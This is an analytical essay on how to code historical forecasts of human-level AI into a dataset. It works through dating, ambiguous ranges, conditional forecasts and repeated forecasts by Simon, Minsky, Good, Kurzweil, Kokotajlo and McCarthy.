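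A coder should compare the passage in the two editions and look for a preface or note that updates it. Matching titles are good evidence of a reprint, but they can't rule out revisions. Unless there is a sign that Simon reconsidered the date, the dataset should have one row, dated 1960, with the 1965 book listed as a reprint. A collection built from secondary sources could easily include both versions and count one forecast as two. VŠE Library's bibliography *Herbert Alexander Simon* also lists a 1977 revised edition of the lectures. If the sentence is still there, a coder could mistakenly count from 1977 and date the forecast's deadline to 1997.

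Simon wrote the companion essay for Anshen and Bach's *Management and corporations, 1985* (1960), a symposium volume about business 25 years in the future. He expected the machines in "much less than twenty-five years", which means well before 1985. The date in the book's title therefore doesn't confirm a 1985 forecast, and 1980 fits his words better.

### The possible rows

The table shows the dates that the famous sentence can produce.

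| Treatment | If dated 1960 | If dated 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Single date, end-date reading | 1980 | 1985 |
| Single date, range reading | 1970 | 1975 |
| Two-bound rule | minPY 1980, no maxIY | minPY 1985, no maxIY |
| Not about human-level AI | Excluded | Excluded |

Using the wrong edition shifts both the year of Simon's statement and the forecast date by five years, so the horizon stays at 20 years. The error therefore doesn't affect a test of the joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. The range reading does affect the test, because it cuts the horizon to ten years and puts his forecast outside that window.

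Simon's purpose gives some support to the end date. He was describing the workforce "twenty years hence", so he needed to know what machines could do by then, regardless of when they first became able to do it. This is a good reason to record 1980 as a minPY, but a weaker reason to call it his median.

The companion essay gives a better idea of what Simon expected. He thought that replacing people's eyes, hands and legs was much further off than replacing their brains. He described duplicating the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information as "not far off", and said he would be surprised if it took more than a decade. This forecast is closer to human-level AI than the famous sentence is, because it concerns cognitive abilities and leaves out physical work. It also indicates that he thought success within a decade was more likely than not, so it supports a minPY of 1970. A coder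 who uses only the famous sentence will give Simon a bound ten years later than the one he stated in the same year.

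## Minsky: "within a generation" and a quotation he denied

Simon gave his deadlines in years, but Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tended to use generations and lifetimes, which a coder has to convert to years. The best-known forecast attributed to him gives a range of "three to eight" years, but Minsky said a journalist had made it up.

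Minsky certainly wrote, in a 1967 book, that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Muehlhauser treats this forecast as real evidence of early over-optimism, unlike Simon's sentence about twenty years.

### The length of a generation

In everyday use, a generation lasts about 20 to 30 years. A coder who wants a measured figure can use generation length from biology, which is the average age of parents when their children are born. Allendorf and Ryman (2026), in *Generation Length*, give 23.2 years for human mothers and 30.7 for fathers, which averages to about 27. *Estimating Y-Str Mutation Rates and Tmrca Through Deep-Rooting Italian Pedigrees* reports a longer average of 33.57 years between father and son, based on 692 births in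 Italian family trees. Minsky may also have meant a generation of researchers, whose careers can last 40 years.

The table counts each of these from 1967, with the measured figures rounded to whole years.

| Meaning of "generation" | Years | End-date reading | Range reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday use, short | 20 | 1987 | 1977 |
| Everyday use, middle | 25 | 1992 | 1979 |
| Measured, both parents | 27 | 1994 | 1980 |
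| Everyday use, long | 30 | 1997 | 1982 |
| Measured, Italian fathers and sons | 34 | 2001 | 1984 |
| A research career | 40 | 2007 | 1987 |

Using the measured figures instead of the round ones makes the row look more exact but not more accurate, because Minsky was probably not thinking about parents' ages. The biologists Allendorf and Ryman point out that a population with overlapping generations has no single "generation", only an average interval. For species with poor data, they suggest repeating an analysis with several generation lengths to see how much the results change. A coder can do the same with 20, 25 and 30 years.

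The choice of reading can affect whether Minsky's forecast fits the joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Under the end-date reading, it fits if a generation lasts 20 or 25 years, but not if it lasts 27 or more. Under the range reading, it fits only if a generation lasts at least 30 years.

"Convinced" suggests much more than a 50% chance by the end of the generation, which favors an earlier date. But it doesn't indicate how much earlier, and the midpoint is only a convention. The two-bound rule avoids that problem but still requires a length for a generation, since the minPY is 1987 if a generation is 20 years and 1997 if it is 30. The later year is the safer bound because it holds for any everyday meaning of "generation".

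### What "few" and "substantially" allow

Minsky's forecast allows for a few human abilities that machines still lack, but there is no agreed list of "compartments" to count. If language is one compartment out of twenty, a machine with the other nineteen and no language would satisfy "few", but hardly anyone would call it human-level.

"The machine's realm" is vague as well. Just before the forecast, Minsky wrote that machines had begun to play games and learn to play them, handle abstract mathematical problems, and deal with expressions in ordinary language. If a start is enough to put a compartment in that realm, several were already there by 1967 and the forecast was modest. But if machines have to match people in each compartment, the milestone is close to human-level AI. The more demanding reading seems right, because a start in most areas would not "substantially" solve the problem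 of creating AI.

Researchers might solve the problem of how to build human-level AI years before anyone has the computers or the money to build it.

All of these doubts make the milestone easier than human-level AI, a difference the single-date rule ignores. Under the two-bound rule, a strict coder should leave the minPY for human-level AI empty, since the forecast may give a date only for partial AI. A more relaxed coder could enter 1997 and mark it as approximate, reasoning that Minsky was writing about intellect as a whole and expected only small gaps. The wording matters much less for scoring, because the forecast failed on any demanding reading. Even in 2007, the latest date in the table, machines could not hold a sensible conversation or understand a simple story.

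### "Within our lifetime"

In 1961, when he was 33, Minsky said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". If he expected to live to 70, his lifetime would end in 1997, or in 2007 if he expected to live to 80. He died in 2016, at 88, but a coder should not use that year because Minsky could not have known it in 1961.

"Our" may also include other people. In his next sentence, Minsky said he believed that Simon and his colleagues shared his view. Simon was 11 years older than Minsky and would turn 70 in 1986, while a listener aged 20 would turn 70 in 2011. The end of "our lifetime" can therefore vary by 25 years, even if everyone expects to die at the same age.

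Using the speaker's own life expectancy creates a further problem for tests of the Maes–Garreau law, the idea that people expect a technology to arrive near the end of their lives. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the speaker's lifespan for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of the forecast dates fell within five years of the speaker's expected death. If a coder dates "within our lifetime" to the speaker's expected year of death, the two dates match automatically, so the row supports the law even if the speaker expected AI much sooner.

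But because Minsky said "may", a dataset of timelines should leave the remark out or leave its date empty. A person who gives an event a 10% chance can truthfully say that it may happen, so the remark doesn't imply that AI is more likely than not by any year, or less likely than not. The two-bound rule therefore gives neither a minPY nor a maxIY. Minsky did say that he was "very optimistic", but about the "eventual outcome" of the work, which has no deadline.

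Minsky's other statements from that time don't supply the missing date. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, his January 1961 survey of the field, he wrote that intelligent machines would strongly influence the coming era and "quite possibly" dominate it, but that his purpose was "not to guess about what the future may bring". At a panel discussion that year, he offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could read printed letters faster than a person if properly programmed. In the exchange that Muehlhauser quotes, John Pierce, research director at Bell Labs, called these "nice bets" but asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see them settled.

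### "Three to eight years"

On November 20, 1970, *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach wrote that Minsky had recently told him "with quiet certitude" that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Within months it would reach genius level, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable".

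There is considerable evidence that Minsky never said this, though it would be an unusually good forecast to code. Its range is 1973 to 1978, so the single-date rule gives 1975 (rounded down), and the two-bound rule gives a maxIY of 1973 and a minPY of 1978. The milestone is human-level AI, with five examples of what the machine should do.

Muehlhauser collected most of this evidence. Pamela McCorduck, in her history of AI, reports that Minsky was so upset by the article that he wrote "a long rebuttal and denial" of the quotations. The historian Daniel Crevier writes that Minsky "vehemently denied" making the statement and issued a letter denouncing the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up". These accounts all seem to depend on Minsky's own word, so they amount to one denial. He also had an obvious reason to disown a forecast that made him look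 foolish.

Bert Raphael, one of the robot's creators, told McCorduck that many direct quotations in the article were "imaginary or completely out of context". He had spent a lot of time with Darrach, but at Stanford, so he could not say what Minsky had told Darrach at MIT. He had also been Minsky's doctoral student, so he was not neutral.

Raphael's most damaging testimony is about the robot. Darrach described walking behind it as it rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour and looked into one room after another. In the fourth room it found a block on a platform, pushed a ramp into place, drove up and knocked the block off. Raphael said that his team was changing computer systems throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything. Crevier adds that the robot could barely get along a straight corridor. If Raphael was right, Darrach invented a scene he claimed to have watched, and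 he might also have invented a quotation.

Other errors in the article are weaker evidence. Darrach misspelled the robot Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing", but a careless reporter can still quote someone correctly. Darrach's claim that Shakey could explore the moon for months, given the right equipment and basic instructions, is more worrying because it exaggerates what the machine could do, as the disputed quotation does.

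The forecast also fits poorly with what Minsky had written three years earlier. If he made it, he had cut his estimate from a generation to at most eight years. Minsky later recalled sharing John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take "four to four hundred years", but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981. Later disappointments may have partly shaped his memory of being cautious in 1970.

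Darrach wrote that many other AI researchers thought Minsky's dates "somewhat wishful", and that "give us 15 years" was a common remark. Even 15 years was probably optimistic by the standards of the time. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50.

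The most useful missing evidence is Minsky's rebuttal. In 2016, Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy. It might show whether Minsky denied the whole conversation or only the dates, and whether Darrach left out a condition he had attached. It might also contain Minsky's own estimate, which would make a much better row than the quotation. Until someone finds it, the evidence favors Minsky but doesn't prove that he never said anything similar.

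### Keep, drop, flag or credit to Darrach

Some compilers keep the quotation. Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky*, an entry in the AGIRecord tracker, credits him with a 1970 forecast for 1978. The entry attributes the failed forecast to stalled progress in symbolic AI, which relied on explicit symbols and rules, and does not mention his denial.

Keeping the row for the *Life* quotation can also exclude a better one. AI Impacts removed forecasts that the same person had made less than ten years apart, so at most one of Minsky's statements from 1961, 1967 and 1970 can remain. If the coder chooses the *Life* quotation, which Minsky denied, it replaces a sentence that he published himself, and his minPY becomes 1978 instead of 1997.

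Dropping the row protects Minsky's record, but a historian studying what the public heard about AI needs the quotation, since *Life*'s readers saw it whether or not Minsky said it. Someone else may also find the article later and add the row again, not knowing that an earlier coder had rejected it.

Armstrong and Sotala's paper cites Darrach's article as an example of a claim that AI is "just around the corner", and the dataset behind the paper lists Darrach as the forecaster. Listing him avoids attributing disputed words to Minsky, but it credits Darrach with a forecast he did not make. Darrach wrote that he had to smile at his own "instant credulity" on hearing Minsky's dates, and by the end of the article he was "unable to affirm or deny" the warnings he had heard at MIT. The one dated forecast he made in his own voice was about chess. He wrote that a program called Mac Hack would "probably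 master the masters" in four or five years.

Crediting Darrach could also change the date. If the coder treats his article as a collection of expert opinions, the single-date rule means using the median expert's date. Since "give us 15 years" was a common answer, that date would probably be 1985, ten years later than the midpoint of the range Darrach attributed to Minsky.

The spreadsheet error that spoiled the comparison of experts with non-experts also affected Darrach's row. The row was labelled "expert authority", which, as Grace explains, seems to have covered both experts relying on their own intuition and non-experts relying on experts. Darrach fits the second description. Because of the error, the analysis counted a journalist's report of a disputed quotation as an expert forecast, although Armstrong and Sotala had intended to count journalists as non-experts.

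The best option is to keep the row and flag it. The speaker field can read "Minsky, as reported by Darrach", with a note that Minsky denied the quotation. The main analysis should leave the row out, and a second run can include it to show whether it changes the results. It may affect them more than most rows would, because early forecasts are scarce, and AI Impacts had only six from before 1980.

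Separate fields for the speaker and the reporter are useful even when nobody disputes the words. In 1960 the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider reported an estimate by an Air Force study group that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance. Unless the record lists the group as the speaker and Licklider as the reporter, a coder who later found the group's own report could enter the same estimate twice.

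Coders should also check quotations against the original, since even careful writers introduce small changes. Darrach's article has Minsky saying that the machine "will begin to educate itself", while Muehlhauser's copy has "will be able to educate itself", though this doesn't affect the date. Armstrong and Sotala's bibliography corrects the misspelling of the robot's name in the article's title, so readers lose a small sign that the article may be unreliable. Muehlhauser found that the dataset's compilers hadn't seen the primary sources for much of it, and that the primary and secondary sources often disagreed.

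## I. J. Good: four forecasts by one person, one of them conditional

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Turing on codebreaking in the Second World War, made at least four forecasts of very capable machines between 1959 and 1970. Unlike Minsky, whose generations and lifetimes a coder has to convert into numbers, Good gave numbers himself, often with a margin of error. His forecasts raise two new problems for the coder, because one forecast is conditional and all four come from the same person.

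### The four statements

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a research lecture printed by IBM, Good (1959) thought it "odds on" that a really useful artificial brain would be developed within 100 years. If it was, he guessed that it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". Once a machine was good enough, perhaps at a cost of $100 million, people could set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow.

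Muehlhauser quotes Good's other three forecasts. In 1962 Good imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one to match a human baby, then a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine and ask it to design a much larger one. He guessed 1978 for "all this", at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. By 1970 his date was "c. 1994 ± 10".

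| Published | Milestone | Single date | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Really useful artificial brain, if within 100 years | 1979 or 1980 | 20 or 21 |
| 1962 | Machines that design better machines and take over science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | 2000 (end-date reading) or 1982 (range reading) | 35 or 17 |
| 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | 24 |

The milestone in Good's forecasts gets harder over time. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. As with other forecasts of superintelligence, the minPY also applies to human-level AI, but a maxIY does not, because someone could think ultraintelligence unlikely before 1994 and still expect human-level AI by 1985.

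Good seems to have expected almost no gap between the two milestones. In 1959 he thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the size at which the explosion begins, so the transition from no very good machines to many exceedingly good ones would be very short. In the 1965 paper he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. If he was right, all four dates refer to nearly the same moment. A coder can therefore justify putting the statements in one series, but the milestone field should keep Good's own terms, since his theory that the milestones nearly coincide could be false.

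The years in the table's first column are also a choice. Good gave the IBM lecture in December 1958. His 1965 paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. Dating the paper's forecast to the 1963 draft instead of 1965 lengthens its horizon from 35 years to 37.

Good's 1978 and 2000 forecasts are compatible, because anyone who expects a machine in 1978 also thinks it more probable than not by 2000. A coder using the single-date rule with end dates would still record that he postponed the machine from 1978 to 2000 within three years, or within about one if the coder uses the draft. A remark elsewhere in the 1965 paper is better evidence that he changed his mind. Good expected that what people and computers achieved together "by say 1980" would encourage large grants for further development, which he would hardly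 have written if he still expected the machine in 1978. His median had probably moved past 1980, but the paper doesn't show how far.

### What the condition does to the 1959 date

Dividing and multiplying 20 years by 1½ gives about 13 and 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. The geometric midpoint is Good's own 20 years, which gives 1979. The single-date rule uses the ordinary midpoint of the range, which is 1980 after rounding down. The one-year difference is trivial, but it grows with the factor. If Good had written "multiplied or divided by 3", the range would have been about 7 to 60 years and its midpoint 1992.

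Neither 1979 nor 1980 is Good's median for the artificial brain, because both dates apply only if someone builds it by 2059. Good called that "odds on", which means a chance of better than one half but still allows a large chance, perhaps 40%, that nobody would.

Let *q* be the chance of success within 100 years, and let *F(t)* be the chance that success comes within *t* years, given that it comes within the 100. The unconditional chance of success within *t* years is then *q* × *F(t)*. It reaches one half when

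*F(t)* = 0.5 / *q*

Good didn't give a figure for *q* or a full distribution for *F*, so the coder has to supply both. Suppose that *q* is 60%. Suppose also that the 13 and 30 years mark the middle 80% of a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale of ratios. There is then a 10% chance of success before 13 years and a 10% chance of success after 30, provided it comes at all within the century. The calculation has three steps:

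- The unconditional median is where *F(t)* reaches 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%.
- One standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is ln(1.5) / 1.28, or about 0.316, and the 83% point lies 0.967 standard deviations above the center.
- The time is therefore 20 × e^(0.316 × 0.967), or about 27 years.

The median moves from 1979 to about 1986. Other values of *q* that fit "odds on" give quite different years.

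| Chance of success within 100 years (*q*) | Required *F(t)* | Unconditional median |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 98% | 1997 |
| 60% | 83% | 1986 |
| 75% | 67% | 1982 |
| 90% | 56% | 1980 |
| 100% (condition dropped) | 50% | 1979 |

The median also depends on how much of the distribution Good's range is assumed to cover. With *q* at 60%, it is about 1983 if the range covers 95% and in the mid-1990s if it covers only half. The coder chooses both *q* and the coverage, so 1986 belongs in a note beside the row, with those assumptions stated, and should not replace what Good wrote.

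The two-bound rule needs less guesswork. If 20 years is the middle of Good's conditional estimate, the chance of success by 1979 is half of *q*, which cannot be more than 50%. The maxIY is therefore 1979 whatever *q* is. The safe minPY is 2059, the first year for which Good's words imply better than even odds. A coder who overlooks the condition would enter 1979 for both bounds, making the minPY 80 years too early.

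Anyone scoring the forecast also needs to consider its condition. If today's AI systems count as really useful artificial brains, the condition has been met and Good's estimate of 20 years was far too short. If they don't count, the forecast could still lapse in 2059 without being right or wrong about the timing.

### A date or a duration

All of this assumes that the 20 years began in 1959. Good may instead have meant how long a project would take, whenever it started. His sentence estimates "the time it will take to develop" an artificial brain, and it comes from a passage about how much to spend on developing them. A reader of that passage would want to know how many years of work to pay for.

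The 100-year window also makes more sense if the 13 to 30 years are a duration rather than a period starting in 1959. Counting from 1959, the assumptions above give a 54% chance of success in the first 30 years, only 6% in the next 70, and 40% later or never. Someone could believe this if, for example, they thought the known approach would either work soon or run into a fundamental obstacle, but it is a strange pattern. Read as a duration, the forecast is that the work would take 13 to 30 years and would probably be finished by 2059. The row would then have no single date and no maxIY, and its minPY would still be 2059.

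Some evidence supports the date reading. Good then discussed how fast and cheap electronic components might be in ten years, so he had the near future in mind. His 1962 guess of 1978 is also exactly 20 years after the lecture, though that could be a coincidence. But taken alone, the 1959 sentence reads more naturally as a duration. A dataset that needs one early date for Good would do better to use 1978, which he stated without a condition.

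### Which statements to keep

The table applies five rules for repeated forecasts to Good's four statements, using 1979 for the 1959 forecast and the end-date reading for the 1965 one.

| Rule | Statements kept | Forecast date | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest only | 1959 | 1979 | 20 |
| Latest only | 1970 | 1994 | 24 |
| All | All four | 1986 (median of four rows) | 22 (median) |
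| Average | One composite row, dated 1964 | 1987 | 23 |
| At least ten years apart | 1959 and 1970 | 1979 and 1994 | 20 and 24 |

The average is the hardest to defend. It produces a forecast Good never made, assigns it to a year in which he made none, and mixes opinions he still held with ones he had given up. It also breaks Armstrong's rule against choosing a date the speaker did not give.

AI Impacts spaced forecasts by the same person at least ten years apart, on the assumption that a person learns enough in a decade for a new forecast to count as new evidence. A coder who starts with either Good's earliest or his latest forecast keeps both, because 1959 and 1970 are 11 years apart. But a coder who starts with the famous 1965 paper has to drop the other three, which are all within six years of it. If the coder excludes the 1959 forecast because of its condition or its milestone, only one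 of the remaining three can stay. The rule needs a defined starting point, and coders should apply it after deciding which statements qualify.

Keeping all four of Good's statements shows that his date slipped by 15 years in the 11 years between his earliest forecast and his latest. But it also counts him four times when most people are counted once, and many statistical tests treat each row as an independent opinion. AI Impacts found that all six of its forecasts from before 1980 had horizons below the collection's median of 30 years, and put the probability of this happening by chance at 1.6%, the same as getting six heads in six coin tosses. If a coder added Good's 1965 forecast, with its 35-year horizon, six out of seven would be below the median, and the chance of a result at least that lopsided would be about 6%. With so few early forecasts, the decision to include one of Good's can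 change whether the result looks significant.

A reasonable compromise is to keep every row but give each of Good's four forecasts a weight of one quarter. Together they then count as much as anyone else's in a distribution, and a reader can still see how they changed.

Kaj Sotala's early check of the Maes–Garreau law shows how repeat forecasts by the same people affect a whole collection. Assuming that everyone lives to 80, he counted how many forecasts of human-level AI fell within the speaker's expected lifetime. With repeats included, 31 of 65 did (48%), compared with 19 of 46 (41%) when he kept only each person's earliest forecast. So of the 19 repeats he removed, 12 fell within the speaker's expected lifetime and seven fell outside it. People who keep making forecasts may be more optimistic than people who make just one, but 19 statements are too few to establish that. When Sotala measured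 the gap between each forecast date and the speaker's expected death, he used only the earliest forecasts so that a few prolific people would not dominate.

Good's forecasts could be used for or against the law. He was born in December 1916, so on Sotala's assumption he could expect to die in 1996. The earliest date he forecast, 1979, is 17 years before that, too early to fit the law. His forecast of 1994 is only two years before it and seems to fit perfectly. His 1965 forecast of 2000 falls after his expected death, but is close enough to 1996 to support the law.

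### Kurzweil's one date and Kokotajlo's many

Good's forecast date moved much later between 1959 and 1970, while his horizon only grew from 20 years to 24. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has kept the same date. In 1999 he predicted that machines would match human intelligence in 2029, and he was still predicting it in 2024. Using his latest statement instead of his earliest does not change his entry on a graph of forecast dates, but it changes his entry on a graph of horizons from 30 years to five. If a compiler keeps every interview in which he repeats the date, the graph of dates will have a spike at 2029 that represents one man's opinion.

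Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has changed both his forecast date for AGI and his horizon. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from his current group, the AI Futures Project, lists his median dates. The table gives the main changes.

| When | What Kokotajlo said | Median in the project's list |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 30% by 2040 | 2070 |
| Early 2020 | 40% by 2040 | 2050 |
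| November 2020 | About 50% by 2030 for a "point of no return" | 2030 |
| August 2021 | Median of about 2029 | 2029 |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | Median of 2027 | 2027 |
| February 2025 | Median of 2028 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | Median of about the end of 2029 | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | Median of December 2030 | December 2030 |

The project worked out the medians of 2070 and 2050 afterwards from Kokotajlo's percentages, and it marks both with a "maybe". Kokotajlo did not state them at the time. A probability for a single year does not determine the median, which also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over later years. If the chance of AGI is the same every year until it arrives, a 30% chance over the 22 years from 2018 to 2040 means about 1.6% a year and a median of about 2061. On the same assumption, a 40% chance over the 20 years from 2020 means about 2.5% a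 year and a median of about 2047.

A lognormal distribution gives different medians. If one standard deviation multiplies the waiting time by about five, they are very close to the project's 2070 and 2050, so its two guesses are at least consistent with each other. With a factor of only 2.7, the medians are earlier.

| Assumption | 30% by 2040, stated in 2018 | 40% by 2040, stated in 2020 | Apparent revision |
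|---|---|---|---|
| The project's estimates | 2070 | 2050 | 20 years |
| Same chance every year | 2061 | 2047 | 14 years |
| Narrower lognormal | 2055 | 2046 | 9 years |

The size of Kokotajlo's change of mind therefore depends heavily on what the coder assumes. Under the two-bound rule, the coder doesn't have to invent a median, but both statements get a maxIY of 2040, so the coded data don't show that he changed his mind.

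The list shows another 20-year drop during 2020, from 2050 to 2030. Some of the drop may come from the coding, because the 2050 date is an estimated median for human-level machine intelligence, while the 2030 date is a stated 50% for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. Most of the drop was probably real, because within a year Kokotajlo was giving 2029 as the median for his AI timelines.

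Since all these statements fall within eight years, the ten-year rule allows only one row. Keeping the earliest would mean entering 2070, a year Kokotajlo never gave and about 40 years later than his view in January 2026. The latest statement is the better choice for him, unless the purpose is to study how forecasts change.

The best-known date connected with Kokotajlo, 2027, is a poor choice for the row. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman. In a note added that November, they explained that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028. The AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers compared the old most likely year with new medians, which made the postponement look longer than it was.

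His forecasts from later in 2026 are also hard to add to the series, for the same two reasons as Good's. The first is that the milestone changes. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved his median for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Anyone compiling the series who put mid-2028 straight after his AGI date of December 2030 would record a change of two and a half years, but his median for the Automated Coder moved by only about a year and a half. By August that median was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

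The condition changes too. In that August update, the AI Futures Project admitted it had been unclear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed they didn't. From then on, all its forecasts were conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. A coder can't simply add this condition to the older rows, because the forecasters had not agreed on it.

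In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, gave a 35–65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Good's arithmetic applies here too. If a coder thinks there is an 80% chance of no such slowdown, and that a slowdown would rule out arrival before 2028, the unconditional range is 28–52%. At the top of the range, the conditional forecast of 65% easily supports a minPY of 2027, but the unconditional forecast of 52% barely does.

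## McCarthy and Vinge: very wide and deliberately stated ranges

The upper end of Good's 1959 range, about 13 to 30 years, was a little over twice the lower end. In 1977 John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, gave a range whose upper end was a hundred times the lower. With a range that wide, the coded date depends almost entirely on how the coder finds the middle. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named two specific years, but said only that he would be surprised by a date outside that range.

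### The versions of McCarthy's remark

The earliest version of McCarthy's remark that Muehlhauser could find comes from a 1977 article. McCarthy said AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs", which he put at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He believed it would take "five to 500 years". A 1978 article reported the same range for domestic robots. In *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, Guillén Torres quotes another version from 1978, which adds two Maxwells and five Faradays but gives no timeframe.

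In 1981 Minsky said that McCarthy had told a reporter "four to 400 years". When Minsky repeated the line in the 1990s, he added a condition, "if we worked really hard". In lecture slides from March 2004, McCarthy (2004) asked when we would get human-level AI and answered, "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years."

| Year and milestone | Range | Arithmetic midpoint | Ratio midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977, AI | 1982–2477 | 2229 | 2027 |
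| 1978, domestic robots | 1983–2478 | 2230 | 2028 |
| 1981, AI (quoted by Minsky) | 1985–2381 | 2183 | 2021 |
| 2004, human-level AI | 2009–2504 | 2256 | 2054 |

The 1981 version should not have its own row, because it is secondhand, McCarthy may have said it in an earlier year, and Minsky may have misremembered the numbers. The 1978 forecast needs a separate milestone, because a robot could be useful around the house without matching a person's mind. McCarthy may have meant something more demanding, since his 2004 slides mention "smart robot servants" when discussing whether we will ever reach human-level AI. That leaves 1977 and 2004, which are far enough apart to both be kept under AI Impacts' ten-year rule.

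### A forecast, a joke or a refusal

The figure of 1.7 Einsteins is obviously a joke about false precision. The range is harder to classify, because people use "I believe it'll take" to introduce a forecast.

McCarthy's other writing suggests that he was mostly declining to give a date. In a May 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he was confident that machines would ultimately be capable of any intellectual task humans can do. But he thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a program likely to produce it "in a specific time". He wrote more bluntly in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that most AI researchers believed AI required fundamental new ideas, and therefore "it cannot be predicted" when human-level intelligence will arrive.

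McCarthy may have been less cautious at first. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had started the Stanford project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Muehlhauser guesses from this and other evidence that McCarthy's early expectations were similar to Simon's and Minsky's. If so, he wrote the 1973 memo near the end of the decade he had allowed himself. This shouldn't become a row for 1973, though, because Moravec was describing a goal rather than a forecast, and he reported it 25 years later.

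Even as a refusal to forecast, "five to 500 years" contains some information, because McCarthy seems to have meant the low end seriously. In 2007 he wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Thirty years earlier was 1977, so on this view only the right ideas were missing when he gave the range, and someone could have had them at any time.

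McCarthy probably meant that the wait for the Einsteins' breakthroughs explained the wide range, so the need for them belongs in a note and the condition field should stay empty. The Einsteins could also be a condition on the forecast, as Good's "if it is done during the next 100 years" was. The five to 500 years would then start when the Einsteins arrived, and the row would have no date. This reading is hard to believe, because a field that already had its breakthroughs would hardly need another 500 years.

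### Two midpoints 202 years apart

The arithmetic midpoint of McCarthy's range is half the sum of the two waits:

(5 + 500) / 2 = 252.5 years

The ratio midpoint, which mathematicians call the geometric mean, is the square root of their product:

√(5 × 500) = 50 years

Fifty years is ten times the lower end and a tenth of the upper end. Counted from 1977, the arithmetic midpoint gives 2229 (rounded down) and the geometric midpoint gives 2027. The geometric calculation has to use waits instead of calendar years. Multiplying 1982 by 2477 and taking the square root would give 2215, a figure that depends on where our calendar starts.

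Each midpoint is the speaker's median only if the probability is spread in a particular way. For 2229 to be McCarthy's median, he must have thought AI equally likely to arrive in any year from 1982 to 2477, which gives each year a chance of about 0.2% and puts the chance of AI by 2027 at only 9%. For 2027 to be his median, he must have thought AI equally likely to arrive in each doubling of the wait, so that five to ten years was as likely as 250 to 500. There are about 6.6 doublings between five and 500, so each has a chance of about 15%. The average chance per year would then fall from 3% between years five and ten to 0.06% between years 250 and 500.

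Giving each year equal weight is reasonable when the range is narrow or when something outside the forecast fixes both ends, such as the start and end of a funded project. In a narrow range, the choice of weighting makes little difference. The "three to eight years" that *Life* attributed to Minsky has an arithmetic midpoint of 5.5 years and a geometric midpoint of 4.9 years.

Giving each doubling equal weight suits a speaker who doesn't know how big the problem is, and it fits McCarthy better than the arithmetic midpoint, which barely depends on his lower figure. Changing "five" to "fifty" would move the midpoint by about 22 years, while changing "500" to "1,000" would move it by 250. McCarthy presumably meant the "five" to count. The "four to 400" version changes both numbers but keeps the ratio of 100 between them.

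McCarthy's reasoning suggests a third possibility, that the chance of someone having the crucial idea is the same every year until it happens. If a wait of under five years is as likely as one of over 500, each has a probability of about 3%, and the annual chance is about 0.7%. The median wait is then 102 years, which gives a median date of 2079.

This assumption also explains how McCarthy could repeat the range 27 years later. If the annual chance never changes, 27 years without success don't affect how much longer the wait will be. With equal weight per doubling, they should have made the remaining wait much longer, because much of the probability lies in the early years. A consistent forecaster using that weighting who started with a median of 2027 would have moved it to 2093 by 2004, but the range McCarthy gave that year has a ratio midpoint of 2054. He probably did no such calculation,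 which is another reason to treat the range as an expression of ignorance.

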